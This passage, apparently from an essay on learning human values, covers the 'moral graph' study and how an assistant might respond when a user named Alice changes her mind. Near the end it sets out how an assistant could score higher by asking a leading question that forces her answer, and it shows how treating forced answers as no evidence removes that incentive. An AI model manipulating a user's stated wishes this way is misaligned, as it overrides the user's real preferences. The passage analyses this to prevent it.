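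4. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values. Suppose three values each point to A, and A points to D. If a value with no incoming arrows scores 1, PageRank's usual setting gives A a score of 3.55 and D a score of 4.02. D ranks first with only one incoming arrow because it improves on A, which improves on the other three.

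In the follow-up survey, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair. On the abortion question, Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion. The value these people expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more participants' judgements were added, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers see this as a sign that the method brings out expertise. This is one example, and it rests on about 13 conversations, since the value appeared in 22 per cent of the 60.

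The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been approving a persuasive story rather than the change itself. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Writing a second story with the change reversed would test for it, because participants who were judging the values should reject the reversed version.

They also report that the graph had only one small cycle, meaning a loop in which each value is wiser than the one before. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because a graph with 100 arrows among 85 values has few loops of any kind. Even if the arrows pointed at random, a loop of three would be a cycle only a quarter of the time, and longer loops less often.

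In Alice's case, the graph could show at most that people generally consider one value wiser than another. If most participants agreed that balancing health with enjoyment is wiser than avoiding all temptation, that would support following her new request only if she wants that balance, not if she is just hungry. The arrows also record what 500 Americans thought at one time, and the researchers do not know how well the process would work in countries with very different cultures.

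### Acting while unsure

An assistant that cannot tell why Alice has changed her mind can still respond sensibly, and asking her is often worth the annoyance. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that she has a passing craving and a 40 per cent chance that she has really reconsidered. The assistant loses 10 points for giving in to a craving, 8 for refusing a considered request, and 1 for asking. Her answer identifies the true reason 90 per cent of the time.

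| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Order at once | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Refuse | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 + 0.1 × (6 + 3.2) = 1.9 |

With these numbers, asking is better than refusing if the answers are right more than about 76 per cent of the time. They may be right less often than that, because people forget or invent their reasons. If the assistant had soothed Alice, she would sincerely explain that she used to worry too much.

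Waiting does little harm when a request isn't urgent. Alice, for example, could have told the assistant beforehand to lift her ban only if she still wanted that a day later. A craving would fade by then, and if she had instead received good news from her doctor, she would only eat her burger a day late. The delay doesn't protect against lasting manipulation. It also favours the old preference, so a learner that waits for months can prevent legitimate change.

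An assistant can also assign probabilities to both explanations instead of settling on one, which reduces its incentive to influence the answer. Suppose it earns 10 points for satisfying a wish for fast food, 6 for satisfying a wish for healthy food, and nothing for serving the wrong wish. There is a 40 per cent chance that Alice wants fast food and a 60 per cent chance that she wants healthy food. An honest question reveals her wish, so the assistant can expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.6 points. A leading question always makes her say "fast food". If the assistant's objective treats her answer as final, the leading question earns 10 points and is the better plan. If the assistant instead treats a forced answer as no evidence, its probabilities don't change, and it can expect at most 4 points after a leading question, which makes the honest question the better plan.

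*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this kind of manipulation in general. It reports a full solution for agents that hold probabilities over possible utility functions, though no general agents of that kind were known at the time. The example also assumes that Alice already has a wish and the question only reveals it. If months of conversation change the wish itself, her answer will be true when she gives it.

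If the assistant is still unsure, it can prefer actions that are easy to undo. It could order one burger and leave the standing instruction in place, so that tomorrow's request starts from the same point. Similarly, a developer training on new comparisons can keep the old ones and the old reward model. Small steps can still add up, and a hundred such exceptions would change the user's diet.

Because nobody can undo a kidney transplant, a hospital could use a model of someone's judgement only where the person's early and late rules lead to the same choice of patient. If the rules matched on 85 per cent of comparisons, doctors would have to decide the other 15 per cent, preferably after asking the person why the rule had changed.
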